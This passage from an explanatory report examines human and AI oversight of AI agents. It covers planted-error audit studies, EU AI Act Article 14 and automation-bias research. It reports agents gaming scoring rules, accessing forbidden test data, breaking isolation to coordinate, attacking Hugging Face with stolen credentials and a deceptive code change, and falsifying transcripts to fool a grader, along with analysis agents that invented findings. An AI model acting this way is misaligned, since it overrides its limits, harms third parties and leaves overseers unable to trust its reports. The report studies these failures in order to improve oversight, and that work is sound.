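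Eight reviewers are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the agent made no difference, random assignment would put the four best reviewers in the same group one time in 35. The reviewers timed themselves, and the main text gives neither a confidence interval nor the time they actually took. Some reports that matched no planted error may describe real faults.

Even with the audit agent, reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors. Language models did much better in a test on a different project. They were given DiscoveryAgent's records and a list of 50 claims, half of them falsified, and the best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.965 out of 1. Checking a list is easier than finding errors anywhere in a paper, so reviewers might do better if an agent first turned the paper into a list of claims and checked each one, though Queen and colleagues did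 not try this.

The reviewers also corrected the agent. In one session, it reported a numerical inconsistency, but the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then recognised that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its claim.

An audit agent also helped uncover a real leak in the same project. It traced some stored predictions to a download of the held-out test data, which DiscoveryAgent had been told not to access, and identified the round in which this happened. The team restored an earlier version, blocked the websites involved and repeated the later rounds.

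Other faults are harder to recognise even when the records are complete. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes and grouped them by the first letters of their names. It put all genes starting with "CD" in one family, although those letters label molecules on the surface of cells whether or not the genes are related. The code ran as written, and an ordinary statistical test would not have flagged the mistake. A later audit exposed this definition of a family, but someone had to know enough biology to see that it invalidated that round's conclusion.

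### How investigators checked their AI analysts

Reviewers who rely on AI to read the evidence also have to check the AI's work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a very large case of this problem. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

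Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read all this themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of reports.

The investigators read selected passages and compared them with the reports. This was slow because both the messages and the reports were hard to understand without their context. The team also tested parts of the analysis against small samples:

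- To check the reconstructed timeline, it compared the estimates with the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI supplied.
- To check whether the transcripts were complete, it drew 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.
- To check a search for falsified transcripts, it used cases it already knew about. The search had found 96 such transcripts but missed several of the known ones, so the true number was probably higher.

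These checks need few human hours because they test a whole method on a sample, but they cannot catch every mistake. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Asking a second agent did not always help. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change. Both analysis agents used the same model, and both accepted the attackers' point of view too readily.

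METR acknowledges that it could not verify every anecdote in its report and might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. That risk was plausible because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company. The investigators still judged that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, though they expected that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

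### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers under Article 14 must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse a result. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

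The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The abilities in Article 14 help a doctor who has reason to doubt one prediction, but they are less useful against a shortcut, which shows up as a pattern across many patients. A doctor in the two-hospital example would see one X-ray and one score at a time, and could override the score without learning that the model reads the hospital's mark. Someone would have to compare results between hospitals or test the model directly to find that out. A right to override individual predictions therefore cannot replace an audit before use, or continued monitoring by someone who sees the results together.

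Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that rules of this kind describe what overseers should be able to do, but give little indication of whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

### Does people's attention last?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI systems gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can assess them. Most of its requests are routine, so the person gets used to approving them. The person also stops doing the underlying work and loses practice at it. By the time a serious fault appears, the person has stopped paying close attention and may no longer have the skill to recognise it.

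The idea is older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Mitchell and colleagues support their version with several kinds of evidence:

- Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when automation turns operators into passive observers, who then lose track of the situation they are supposed to control.
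- Budzyń and colleagues (2025) observed doctors at several centres who had used AI during colonoscopies, and reported a risk that they lose skill.
- Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) examined how experienced developers oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity during essay writing and found weaker connectivity in people who used a language model.

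The work on passive operators and coding agents is the closest to auditing. The colonoscopy study concerns a real medical skill, but it was observational, so it cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the same centres. Brain connectivity during essay writing does not show whether someone would miss a fault in a model. None of the four studies followed people who audit prediction models, so it is unknown whether, or how quickly, their judgement would decline.

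Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a fluent explanation can itself persuade a tired reviewer. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, agents may learn to write whatever such reviewers approve.

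Several of the paper's proposed remedies would fit a model audit. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the auditor's, and regularly examine some models without its help. Nobody who benefits from a model's approval should review it. Organisations could also plant known errors in the material to measure whether reviewers still catch them, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test staff. They could use the same planted errors to measure the accuracy of both the auditor and the reviewers.

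Such monitoring has drawbacks. An employer could use the results to judge staff, and reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors and neglect everything else. People also tend to dislike tools that force them to think before accepting an answer. Mitchell and colleagues still urge developers, and the organisations that use agents, to adopt these or similar measures, but they have not tested the measures together and call for more research.

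### Reading what the agents already wrote

Oversight can sometimes work without constant attention. Ganesan recorded four incidents in which the Infinity Machine's agents exploited a weak scoring rule. In two, the agents described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

In one task, agents built neural networks to add ten-digit numbers and scored better for using fewer adjustable parameters. One agent appeared to reduce the count to one by writing four of the network's weights into the program as fixed constants, but a stricter count gives five. The agents mentioned this loophole when the system prompted them to list risks for a reviewer.

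In the other task, agents searched telescope data for planets, which slightly dim a star's light as they pass in front of it. The scoring rule put no limit on the credit for dips that occurred only once or twice. One agent noted in its research notebook that it could get extra credit from these dips, and submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs. Ganesan then required at least three dips for a normal claim and capped the credit for claims with fewer.

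Agents also reported some of Ganesan's own errors, such as a checking program that crashed because parts of it had never been filled in. Ganesan concludes that detecting problems by reading the notebooks takes little effort. A person can read them once at the end of a run, which avoids much of the passive watching that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

The evidence comes from one operator, who did not search the transcripts systematically for further exploits. Only the scores revealed the other two incidents, so reading the notes would have caught half of the known cases. The agents also had no apparent reason to hide their actions. In the July attack, by contrast, agents believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject a dishonest solution. They looked for ways to alter the record, and METR found falsified entries, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts.
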